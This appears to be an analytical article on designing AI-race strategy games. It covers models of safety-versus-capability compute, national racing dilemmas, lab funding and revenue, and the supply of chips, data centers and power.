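If labs choose too little safety, the obvious remedy is to make them all devote more compute to it. Gan tests this in a model of three companies racing through the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. When the companies put 50% of their compute into capability research and 5% into safety, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Both of those figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats them as illustrative.

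When Gan raises the safety share to 25% for everyone, the companies put all their remaining compute into capability research. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%, because they use some of the extra safety to go faster. A common limit on capability research works much better in the model. The best share for the three companies together is 0.06%, which stretches the period to 69 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If the limit may delay the finish by no more than a year, the best share is 7.7% and the chance of catastrophe is still 47%.

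Competition creates this gap in two ways. Each of the three companies counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and each month it saves improves its odds of winning the prize. A racing company therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month removes 33 times as much danger as the three would require if they decided together. Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, to run into this problem. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but leaves every company free to speed up.

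These numbers are weak evidence of how hard real companies race, because Gan assumed the 50% research share and then set the strength of the competition so that companies would choose it. The model also leaves out what the public would gain from better AI arriving sooner and what people outside the companies would lose in a catastrophe. It is more useful as a warning to game designers that players who can agree on a safety share but not on speed may keep the agreement and still race.

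### When governments choose the pace

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a simpler choice. Two countries each choose between normal development and accelerated development that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI, and it gets a larger benefit than the other. If either country accelerates, the model subtracts a penalty from both countries' payoffs to represent the added danger.

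Suppose the first country to develop AGI gains 10 and the other gains 2. A country that stays at the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a 25% chance of being first, and otherwise the chances are equal. The payoffs then depend on the shared cost:

| Choices | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both normal | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates | 7 for that country, 3 for the other | 5 for that country, 1 for the other |
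| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

With a cost of 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, but both then end up with 5 when they could have had 6. With a cost of 3, it becomes a coordination game, in which each country prefers to do what it expects its rival to do. Trust and inspections can then be enough to keep both at the normal pace. The dividing line in this example is a cost of 2. In general, it equals the increase in a country's chance of being first from accelerating alone, multiplied by the extra benefit of being first.

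Abraham and colleagues then let the countries invest round after round until AGI arrives. Normal development may have a higher payoff than acceleration until then, which can hold an agreement together. In the example with a cost of 1, suppose each country keeps the same pace in every round. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the payoff per round from normal development has to be only 0.11 higher than from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to be 1 higher. Cooperation is therefore harder to sustain when AGI seems close. However, the chance of AGI arriving is the same in every round, and acceleration affects only who gets it first, so the model can't represent a government that slows down to gain time for safety research.

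Repetition also helps in the two-lab example. Suppose the labs play it every turn, and if either breaks the agreement on 8 safety units, both go back to 4 for good. Each lab then does better by keeping the agreement if the chance of another turn is above about 62%. The threat fails if the labs know which turn is last. They will cheat in that turn because nobody can punish them afterwards, so they have no reason to keep the agreement in the turn before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. A facilitator who announces a six-round game may therefore be encouraging the betrayals that the players later discuss.

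Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic about repeated play. The game is again between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in the one-shot version each side does best by sabotaging the other. Repeated play, powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike add to the pressure to compete. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control. In both RAND papers, a large enough shared danger can change what rivals want, but the papers differ on whether playing many rounds helps. One reason may be that the games allow different moves, since a country that can damage its rival's program can get ahead without cutting its own safety budget.

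### What players do about safety

The behavior that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe in Intelligence Rising closely resembles these models. Companies typically put most of their research capacity into basic research that unlocked the next level of AI, even though they spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was. As they approached the most advanced level, they rushed to complete the safety technologies they had skipped, or tried to persuade governments to pay for them.

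In almost all of the 43 games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option to wait. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

In some games, players paused development before reaching AGI to allow time for safety checks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say these pauses often prevented a catastrophe, though they doubt how realistic this is. In almost every game, at least one team also championed AI safety. Formal agreements to slow down were less successful. Only a few games had one, and when the facilitator privately asked each team whether it would comply, usually at least one decided to cheat.

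A team that pauses mid-game has turns left to recover, but a team that delays in the last turn may be giving up its chance to win. Suppose two teams are ready to deploy, each with a 60% chance of passing the safety check, and both can win. If both deploy, the chance of a good ending is 36%, because both must pass. If one waits, the chance rises to 60%, but only the rival can win. Waiting makes sense for a team only if it values a rival's safe victory at more than 60% of its own.

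### Rules, roles or players?

Players probably did not act out of ignorance. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the participants were working in AI development or governance or training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, where concern about AI risk is widespread.

The rules probably explain part of this. If safety technologies matter only at the final check, teams lose little by leaving them until late, as in the dice example above. But the rule that teams must assign all their talent every turn can't be the whole explanation, because they could have assigned that talent to safety throughout the game.

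Players' choices also seem to depend on their roles. Players generally portrayed AI companies as less responsible than either government, especially near the end of the game, and China as at least as careful about safety as the United States. The same kinds of people played all the roles, so the difference probably comes from what they thought each role required. This makes the games hard to use as evidence about how companies behave, since reckless play may reflect players' worries about AI companies. Companies also start with more research capacity, so they face a more direct temptation to deploy.

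The record isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. The facilitators also designed the game, and they filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Researchers could test the explanations better by running the same scenario repeatedly and changing one thing at a time. One group could play with a hidden final turn, another with a risk of accidents in every turn, and a third with role sheets that reward a company when anyone develops AI safely. If players in all three groups still spent late on safety, the rules would be a much less likely cause.

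### How real laboratories divide compute

OpenAI's spending gives a rough idea of how a real company divides its compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on running models for users. That is about 71% for research and development and 29% for users, while Gan's starting point is 55% for research of both kinds and 45% for customers. Most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other development work rather than the final training runs of models it released. A game that puts all capability compute into one big training run therefore leaves out the larger part of the cost.

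The estimate doesn't separate safety from other research, and Gan's 5% is an assumption, not a figure from any laboratory's accounts. Even a company that wanted to publish its safety share would have to decide what counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could report a high or low share for the same work.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people, and pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this safety work over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests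 for chips.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, the safety share could have become small, because the pledge covered a fifth of the compute secured by July 2023, not the compute it acquired later. If a company's compute doubles every year, 20% of today's stock is 10% of next year's and just over 1% of the stock after four years. Players who negotiate a safety share need to settle whether it applies to the compute they have now or to their total in each turn, and who is allowed to check.

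## How do funding and revenue work in the game?

Where a player's capital comes from affects what it costs in control, secrecy and time. A designer might attach costs like these to each source:

| Source | Cost in control | Cost in secrecy | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product revenue | Little, unless a few customers dominate | Rivals can study the product | Money arrives gradually |
| Investors | Shares, and perhaps votes | Investors see the accounts; a stock market listing shows them to everyone | Weeks to months of negotiation |
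| Debt | None while the borrower keeps paying | Lenders see the accounts | Quick money, then years of repayments |
| State subsidy | Conditions on what to build | Officials check the company's claims | A wait for the next budget |
| Merger | Shared or lost | The partner sees everything | Negotiation, then reorganization |
| Nationalization | All of it | The state sees everything | Possibly a single turn |

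### What each source costs

A lab can sell a product without giving up shares, but doing so takes chips away from research and can endanger everyone. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* proposes a game in which each new model earns its lab capital but may turn out to be dangerous.

The same essay would have each investor played as an individual who buys stakes in companies, collects dividends and gains some say in what the companies do. How much say investors get should depend on how badly they want to invest. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its seven founders own only about 10% of the company (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026), yet they jointly direct 50.1% of the votes on key matters (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic's IPO*, 2026).

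Anthropic gave up more secrecy when it went public. Its prospectus disclosed its finances in full for the first time, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. The company filed confidentially in June, published the prospectus on October 26 and began trading on November 19. In a game with three-month turns, this process would take about two turns, and rivals could read the accounts before the money arrived.

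Debt doesn't dilute ownership, but it makes a bad turn more dangerous. Suppose a lab borrows enough to buy 50 units of compute and must repay the price of 60 units two turns later. If each unit earns half its own price per turn, the lab earns the price of 50 units by then and must find the price of 10 more elsewhere. If sales fall by half, the shortfall grows to the price of 35 units. Long contracts with cloud providers carry a similar risk. Daily Sabah reports that Anthropic can't cancel many parts of its computing agreements, or must pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

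Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of that came from changes in the value of its financing agreements, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Most of these agreements were convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, which increased its reported loss. The operating loss, which excludes these financing effects, was about $1.3 billion. If a facilitator subtracted the net loss from a player's cash, the player's company would go bankrupt even though it was close to breaking even.

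### The revenue loop

Revenue can compound when a lab spends it on more compute. In an invented example, a lab starts with 100 units of compute. Each unit that serves customers for a turn earns enough to buy another half unit, which is ready the next turn (real hardware often takes longer). The lab uses its remaining units for research. If it uses a share *d* of its compute to serve customers every turn, its research compute *n* turns after the start is 100 × (1 − *d*) × (1 + *d*/2)ⁿ.

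| Round | Research compute, deploying 40% | Research compute, deploying 60% | Total so far, deploying 40% | Total so far, deploying 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 4 | 104 | 88 | 322 | 247 |
| 6 | 149 | 149 | 596 | 510 |
| 7 | 179 | 193 | 775 | 703 |
| 9 | 258 | 326 | 1,248 | 1,281 |

The lab that deploys 60% has less compute for research than the lab that deploys 40% until round 7, when it has 193 units against 179. If research accumulates from round to round, its total doesn't catch up until round 9. A game of four to six rounds, such as Intelligence Rising, would be over by then. A lab that deploys nothing would do 600 units of research in six rounds, slightly more than the lab that deploys 40%. With fixed shares, a short game therefore rewards players for neglecting revenue.

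Players who can change their split each turn can do better. A lab that deploys everything for three rounds grows to about 338 units, and can then do 1,013 units of research over the last three. Deploying a unit increases total research only if more than two turns remain after the current one, because it takes two turns to make up for the research it displaced. A player who works this out will pursue customers for the first half of the game and then switch entirely to research.

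Real companies can't easily sell first and research later, because a product that nobody improves loses its appeal. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched its GPT-6 model in September 2026, then barely grew for two months. People familiar with the matter largely blamed a lackluster successor, GPT-6.2, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). A game can copy this by cutting revenue per unit by a quarter for each turn without a new model. Selling first then yields 793 units of research instead of 1,013.

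The earnings rate the designer chooses matters just as much. If each deployed unit earned one new unit per turn, the lab that deploys 60% would have more research compute from round 5 onward.

### Why leaders run away

If two labs deploy the same share, the loop alone doesn't change the ratio between them. A lab with 200 units and one with 100 both grow by 30% a turn when they deploy 60%, so the larger one stays twice as big.

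The ratio of the larger lab's compute to the smaller lab's grows when part of the cost is the same for everyone. If every lab needs 60 units of research per round to keep its model competitive, a lab with 200 units can deploy 140 and a lab with 100 can deploy only 40. The larger lab grows by 35% in the first round and the smaller one by 20%. By the start of round 6, the larger lab has three times as much compute as the smaller one. A third lab with only 60 units could never grow, because it would have nothing left to deploy.

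Compounding can also help a player with bad luck. In the Intelligence Rising session where China attacked Alphabet, China's player invested heavily in cyber power from the first round. The player's dice rolls failed in the first two rounds, but the investment's recurring benefits still gave China a commanding lead.

Designers can slow the leader by capping purchases or by making additional compute more expensive. This table applies each rule to the same two labs:

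| Rule | Leader at the start of round 6 | Follower at the start of round 6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1,123 | 364 | 3.1 |
| No lab can add more than 50 units per turn | 450 | 295 | 1.5 |
| Each lab pays double after its first 50 units in a turn | 692 | 327 | 2.1 |

The cap narrows the ratio most, but it can also speed up the race. The leader needs to deploy only 100 units to earn the 50 it may add, and it gains nothing from further sales. By round 6 it could put the other 350 of its 450 units into research, although 60 would be enough to keep its model competitive.

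When prices rise, the leader still has a reason to keep selling. However, the rule in the table bases each lab's price on its own purchases, whereas a real shortage would raise the price for everybody. If the leader's orders double the common price, the follower's first-turn growth also halves, from 20 units to 10. A designer who wants to protect smaller labs has to give them a discount or reserve some chips for them.

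Letting investors lose confidence is another possible remedy, and the least predictable of these rules. In a version of the example where investors match each lab's revenue, the leader's advantage at the start of round 6 is only 1.5 to 1 if investors desert it after two turns, but 7.6 to 1 if they desert the follower instead.

Investors may well abandon the company that is behind. OpenAI earns less than Anthropic and loses far more, and some of its investors have grown more worried about its finances. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI recently reduced the size of its latest funding round and its target valuation. A collapse in investor confidence hurts a company most when it has promised to spend much more than it earns, whether or not it is ahead.

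Confidence can also change for reasons no company controls. Potential buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October 2026, according to The Paypers, and at $1.4 to $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances. After the Nasdaq 100 share index fell 6.4% on November 5, the valuation under discussion dropped to $1.2 to $1.3 trillion. Two weeks later, the company completed a record share sale. A game could use one confidence score for the whole market and another for each company's results, but six-month turns would be too long to show these changes.

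Players can also attack a leader's income. One sample action in Contrary Sim is to release a model openly to undercut the leading lab's revenue. If competition halves what each deployed unit earns, a lab that deploys 60% grows by 15% a turn instead of 30%. The lab giving its model away loses sales too, so this suits a player with little revenue to protect.

Smaller labs can also merge. Two labs with 100 units each, both paying the fixed research cost of 60, earn 40 new units a turn between them. A merged lab pays that cost once and earns 70. However, one player has to give up command and then needs another role in the game.

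### Public and private money

A company can usually spend only what it earns or persuades others to provide. A government can raise taxes, borrow much more, and change the rules that hold companies back. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise that explored these choices. Participants advised the American president after learning that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for direct government support.

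Participants debated what was holding AI companies back. They often favored capital investment and looser energy rules, and saw opportunities to give companies access to sensitive data, including classified data. At the earlier illustrative price of $60,000 per working chip, $200 billion would buy about 3.3 million chips, which would need 5,000 megawatts. A subsidy of that size would achieve little if the grid couldn't supply the power. Permission to build power plants might help a company that already had plenty of money.

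These preferences are weak evidence about what governments would give up to support AI. RAND's summary doesn't mention a budget for participants, and Girven, who described the exercises for RAND, says each session lasted only two hours. Participants also had to judge whether the company's technical claims were true, so a company that asks the state for money may have to reveal what its system can do.

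Payload's *The Pentagon and Silicon Valley Game Out The Tech Arms Race* describes a game in which both sides made investment decisions. The Aerospace Corporation, an American research organization, convened the game, and Lux Capital designed it. As in *No Man's Land*, government employees played the company heads and people from the private sector played the officials. Each of the four rounds represented the passage of one annual defense bill. Companies could respond to commercial demand at any point in a round, but the timing of public funding depended on the political calendar.

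The players tried to beat China to milestones in several fields of AI. Sam Ramji, the head of an AI start-up, told Payload that his team lost out in one round because the government had invested too little in AI models for biology and too much in cybersecurity. The commercial market for cybersecurity was huge, while the one for biology was small.

Public money makes the most difference where customers won't pay enough, even though a field with eager customers may look like the better investment. Suppose each field needs 6 units of money to reach its milestone, and private customers will provide 10 for cybersecurity and 1 for biology. If the government has 5 units, giving them all to biology achieves both milestones. Giving them to cybersecurity raises that field's total to 15 but leaves biology at 1, so only cybersecurity reaches its milestone.

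Companies could also raise money abroad, but American government players might later cut off a company with certain foreign backers, especially Chinese ones. Debra Emmons, Aerospace's chief technology officer, said that companies which raised a lot of foreign money before the crackdown seemed to get ahead. The revenue loop helps explain why, since at 30% growth per turn, 30 extra units in round 1 become 66 by round 4, and a company that then loses 20 units of government funding is still 46 ahead. Emmons's observation comes from a few sessions, but a designer who wants foreign money to be risky should make the penalty grow with the benefit.

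In Contrary Sim, the leading lab faces investors who demand revenue, and its goals include keeping the government from nationalizing it. Nationalization transfers a company's compute to the state without increasing the world total. If a government with 20 units takes over a lab with 100, it controls 120. The state also takes on the lab's bills and has to decide whether to keep serving the customers whose payments covered them.

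### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors with very different finances. OpenAI's results for the third quarter of 2026 come from reports of a private investor call. Anthropic's come from its own disclosures, where part-year figures are normally unaudited. The revenue figures in the table are from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and the operating losses are from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

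| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $10 billion | About $17 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | Nearly 50% | About 47% |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Operating costs per dollar of revenue | $2.09 | $1.03 |

The Straits Times cautions that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so the gap in sales is less certain than it looks. This difference is less likely to explain the gap in losses. OpenAI needed more than a dollar from investors or savings for every dollar it earned, while Anthropic's revenue nearly covered its operating costs.

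OpenAI said it ended the quarter with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that were available to spend, it would cover operating losses at the third-quarter rate for about three years. But Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. That would be about $188 billion a year if spread evenly over 2027 to 2030. OpenAI's annualized revenue, a projection from current subscriptions and recent use, was $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal target. The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify these revenue figures.

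Even well-connected outsiders can misjudge a company's income. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was approaching $70 billion. Reuters later put annualized revenue for that month at $50 billion, and The Paypers reports that OpenAI projected $70 billion for the end of the year. A facilitator could reasonably give players only a rough estimate of a rival's income.

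Anthropic has also committed about $895 billion to computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months, according to A News. Four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter level would total $68 billion, less than those payments, so the company needs further growth or outside money. It raised more than $107 billion from its public offering and private share sales in November, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

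Anthropic's current compute spending is much smaller. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) reports that the company spent nearly $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and about $5 billion in the third quarter. If both figures cover the same costs, Anthropic earned $1.80 per dollar of compute in the first half and $3.40 in the third quarter. A game that fixes earnings per unit of compute would not reproduce this change. But the $5 billion is less than a third of the company's operating costs for the quarter, so it may not include all of its compute spending.

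Some of Anthropic's money comes from the companies that sell it compute. According to Daily Sabah, Amazon has invested at least $13 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. Google has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic and expects about $114.5 billion of business in return. Amazon and Google can draw on income from their other businesses, which a stand-alone lab doesn't have.

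In a game, a supplier might invest 10 units of money in a lab that spends all 10 on the supplier's chips. The supplier then has its money back and owns part of the lab, the lab has its chips, and no new money has entered the game. If the lab later fails, the supplier loses both its investment and a customer, so a collapse in confidence can spread losses from one player to another.

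## How is the slow supply of chips and data centers modeled?

The labs in the revenue example could use new compute one turn after paying for it. A real order takes longer because it passes through several industries. The chips need fabrication and then packaging, which joins the processor to memory chips from other manufacturers, and the data center needs construction, power and a grid connection.

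### The supply chain as a queue

Each of these steps has a lead time and a capacity, which is the most it can handle in one turn. For example, chip factories might make enough processors for 100 units of compute per turn, while memory makers can supply enough for 80, packaging plants for 60, builders for 90 and power companies for 50. Only 50 new units would come into use each turn, because the scarcest input limits the total. If a government pays to raise the power supply to 90, the total rises only to 60, because packaging is now the limit.

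Orders beyond suppliers' capacity have to wait. If labs order 80 units a turn and suppliers can deliver 50, the backlog grows by 30 a turn. After four turns it stands at 120 units, and a new order waits 2.4 turns before suppliers start on it. Modeling a fixed lead time therefore means assuming that demand stays within capacity.

Lead times add up only when one step has to follow another. Suppose wafers and packaging take one turn each, the building takes three turns and the grid connection takes five. A player who starts everything at once can use the compute after five turns, instead of the ten it would take to do them in sequence. The chips would arrive after two turns and sit idle for three, so the player should apply for the grid connection first and order the chips three turns later.

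Idle chips also fall behind newer ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study of about 500 systems, found that performance per chip in the leading systems rose 1.6-fold per year between 2019 and 2025. If that continues and a turn lasts six months, a chip bought three turns later would do about twice as much work.

### The bookkeeping rule

A game can keep track of all this with one rule. Next turn's compute equals this turn's compute, less what the player retires, plus what the player ordered one lead time ago:

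C(t + 1) = C(t) − R(t) + O(t + 1 − L)

Here C is the player's compute, R is the amount retired, O is the amount ordered and L is the lead time in turns.

In the baseline example, a player starts with 100 units, retires 5% each turn and receives 40 new ones. The total is 95 + 40 = 135 after one turn, then 168, 200 and 230 after the next three. Growth slows because the number of retired units rises with the total. It would stop at 800 units, where the player retires 40 each turn, as many as they receive.

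The retirement rate has to suit the length of a turn. At 5% per turn, the average unit lasts 20 turns, which is five years if a turn represents three months but 40 years if it represents two years, as in Intelligence Rising. *AGI multi-agent alignment simulation* leaves out retirement, though its designers hope to add it. Without retirement, the player in the example would have 260 units after four turns, and that number would never stop growing.

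If a player orders the same amount every turn, and earlier orders are already on their way when the game starts, the lead time makes no difference to the totals. It matters when the player changes plans. In this table, the baseline player doubles its orders to 80 in turn 2, perhaps because a rival has announced a better model:

| Turn | No change | Doubled orders, lead time of one turn | Doubled orders, lead time of three turns |
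|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 135 | 135 | 135 |
| 3 | 168 | 208 | 168 |
| 4 | 200 | 278 | 200 |
| 5 | 230 | 344 | 270 |
| 6 | 258 | 407 | 336 |

With a lead time of three turns, the player gets no benefit from its decision until turn 5. To have the extra compute by turn 3, it would have had to order before the game began. Designers also need to decide what each player has on order at the start. If nothing is on order, the baseline player's compute falls to 95 and then 90 before the first delivery raises it to 126.

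Long lead times discourage players from buying late in a short game. In a six-turn game with a lead time of three, nothing ordered after turn 3 arrives in time to be used, so players may as well stop buying halfway through. Counting compute on order towards the final score would give them a reason to keep buying.

Long lead times also weaken a pause. Suppose all players agree at the start of turn 4 to order no more chips. If the lead time is one turn, the baseline player's compute falls from 200 to 190 in the next turn. If the lead time is three turns, two earlier orders are still on their way, and compute rises to 230 and then 258 before it starts to fall. Players who want a pause to take effect sooner have to stop deliveries as well as orders.

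### Bidding for scarce chips

When players want more chips than suppliers can make, the game needs a rule for dividing them. In an invented example, suppliers can make 60 units this turn at a normal price of 1 per unit. Lab A has 90 to spend, Lab B has 40 and Lab C has 20, and each wants as many units as it can afford.

| Rule | Lab A gets | Lab B gets | Lab C gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
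| Equal quotas | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Every request cut in proportion | 36 | 16 | 8 | 60 |
| Auction | 36 | 16 | 8 | 150 |
| Rising price with extra production | 54 | 24 | 12 | 150 |

Equal quotas protect the smallest lab and make Lab A's extra money useless for buying chips. When companies ask for more compute than their country has available, *AGI multi-agent alignment simulation* cuts every request by the same proportion. This encourages players to exaggerate if they can request more than they can pay for. If Lab A requests 180 units instead of 90, it gets 45 and the others get 10 and 5. The simulation helps prevent this by limiting how much compute a company can acquire per turn, and a designer could also require a deposit on every unit requested.

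In the auction, the labs' bids push the price to 2.5. Each lab gets as many chips as it does when requests are cut in proportion, but the labs spend all their money instead of keeping 90 between them for the next turn. If Lab A borrows another 60 and bids that too, the price rises to 3.5. Lab A gets 43 units, and the others get 11 and 6. The loan adds no compute, so Lab A's gain comes entirely from its rivals.

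If the price can rise, labs can increase the supply by paying more. In the example, suppliers can make another 30 units this turn at a price of 3 each by working overtime or converting production lines, and all the labs pay the same average price. Total supply rises to 90, but the last 30 units cost more than the first 60 combined.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, also makes rapid expansion expensive. It assumes that the world's compute can grow by roughly 50% a year before the extra costs become significant. Those costs have an exponent of 4, compared with 2 for ordinary capital such as machinery. In a simple game version, expanding twice as fast would multiply the extra cost by 16 for compute and by 4 for ordinary capital.

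The real market has elements of several of these rules. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes advanced chips for designers such as Nvidia. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told shareholders in 2026 that he would keep prices stable despite the shortage, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says it will be a long time*. He has also said that TSMC doesn't "play favorites" among its customers, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*. This seems closer to rationing than to an auction, although chip designers can charge their own customers more.

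Access to chips also depends on booking early. Tom's Hardware reports that by early 2025, customers had reserved all of the output of TSMC's Arizona site through 2027. In a game with advance booking, a newcomer with plenty of money may find no chips left to buy for several turns.

Somebody also has to decide what the chipmaker does. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* suggests leaving TSMC to the game masters, since its player would have little to do apart from building chips and expanding. The role would be dull if a fixed rule determined how chips were divided, but a player who could choose between the labs' offers would be one of the most powerful in the game.

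### One pool or separate tracks

Counting chips and power separately lets players make new deals. Suppose Lab A has chips for 100 units of compute but power for only 60, while Lab B has chips for 50 and power for 90. On their own, they can run 60 and 50 units, or 110 in total. If Lab B hosts Lab A's idle chips, they can run 150 in total. If the game tracked only one compute number per lab, the labs would start at 60 and 50 and have no reason to make this deal.

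Governments make similar deals. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes an American agreement with the United Arab Emirates that includes plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Five gigawatts would power the 3.3 million chips in the earlier subsidy example, so filling the campus would take almost seven years even if every imported chip went there.

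A pool can still include some of the supply chain. In *AGI multi-agent alignment simulation*, companies buy compute from their country's pool, and each can use one of its two actions in a turn to make the country's powered capacity grow faster. The three American companies share the benefit, while DeepSeek, the only Chinese company in the game, gets the full benefit of its own action. Each American player is therefore tempted to leave this action to the other two, which may make American infrastructure look slower to grow than the designers intended.

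Other designers want much more detail. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* proposes separate resources for chip fabrication, infrastructure, compute, talent and capital. The essay's author had watched players of The Endgame wonder whether they could simply announce new chip factories in the Texas desert, since no resource rule prevented it. The supplementary materials to *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of competition between states, list separate parameters for processors, the cabinets that hold them, floor space, electricity and cooling water.

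Every extra track takes time to play. Suppose each one adds one minute of discussion per turn, which all the teams hold at the same time, and half a minute per team for the facilitator's updates. With four teams and six turns, that is 18 minutes per track, so replacing one pool with separate tracks for chips, sites and power adds 36 minutes. A four-hour session of Intelligence Rising could fit this in, but it would nearly double the 39 timed minutes of Contrary Sim.

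Longer games may not teach players much more. One commenter on the megagame essay had played both the 90-minute Endgame and the AI Futures Project's exercise of more than six hours, and thought they had learned about as much from each. This is one person's impression of two different games, but it suggests that designers should add a track only when they expect it to change players' decisions. Two tracks, one for chips and one for data centers with power, are enough to produce idle hardware and the resulting deals.

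### Lead times in the real industry

New chip factories take years to add much supply. Wei says a plant takes two to three years to build and another year or two to expand production, according to TweakTown's *TSMC can't keep up with AI chip demand*. *GATE* cites a sample of 635 factories built between 1990 and 2020, which took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, depending on the region. Quartz (2026) reports that slow environmental permitting and a shortage of skilled construction workers cause further delays in the United States.

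TSMC can sometimes add capacity faster. In October 2026, it announced another factory in Tainan, Taiwan, that should reach volume production in the first half of 2028, at most 21 months later, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026). It may have started preparing before the announcement. TSMC is also converting some of its equipment from making older chips to making newer ones. A game could allow this conversion as a quick action that takes chips away from other industries.

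Data centers are faster to build than chip factories. Construction takes from just over a year to about 3.6 years in Epoch AI's tracking, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Epoch AI normally estimates that installing and connecting the equipment takes another 150 days after the roof is complete before the compute is usable, and longer if cooling or power isn't ready.

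Power can take the longest. Neon Vagabond's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, a reposted article, estimates that a typical solar, wind or battery project takes about five years and a transmission line about a decade. The waiting list for gas turbines stretches into the early 2030s. According to the article, the utility AEP Ohio had to pause new data-center connections partly because power infrastructure takes longer to build than data centers.

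The next table converts these times into six-month turns, rounded up:

| Project | Reported time | Lead time in turns |
|---|---|---|
| New chip factory, including expansion of production | 3 to 5 years | 6 to 10 |
| Data center | Just over 1 year to 3.6 years | 3 to 8 |
| Solar, wind or battery project | About 5 years | 10 |
| Transmission line | About 10 years | 20 |

A six-turn game at this pace covers only three years. Players could finish some data centers, but nobody could start a chip factory and benefit much from it before the game ends. The facilitator should therefore set the chip supply schedule in advance and let players compete for shares of it. TSMC plans on a similar timescale. In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company now starts planning with customers at least two to three years ahead.

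Projects also run late or get cancelled. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI pulled out of a planned expansion of its site in Abilene, Texas, and that the town of Lordstown, Ohio, where another of its projects is under way, banned future data centers. A game can represent this risk with a die roll each turn. If a site needs three successful turns of work and a 1 on a six-sided die loses a turn, the site opens on time 58% of the time and takes 3.6 turns on average. Players then have to decide whether to order chips for the planned opening date or allow for a delay.

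### Chips or power?

The largest data centers have grown faster than the baseline player. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment. Colossus 2, which led the ranking in September, had about 946 megawatts. The order is uncertain because about a fifth of Epoch's estimates miss the true value by more than a factor of 1.4.

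Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading system would need 600 megawatts in June 2026, with power needs doubling every year. At that rate, the leading system would need about 800 megawatts by November. The industry seems slightly ahead of that trend, though the gap is within Epoch AI's margin of error. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* also reports faster growth since mid-2024, with the record for a single site doubling every ten months.

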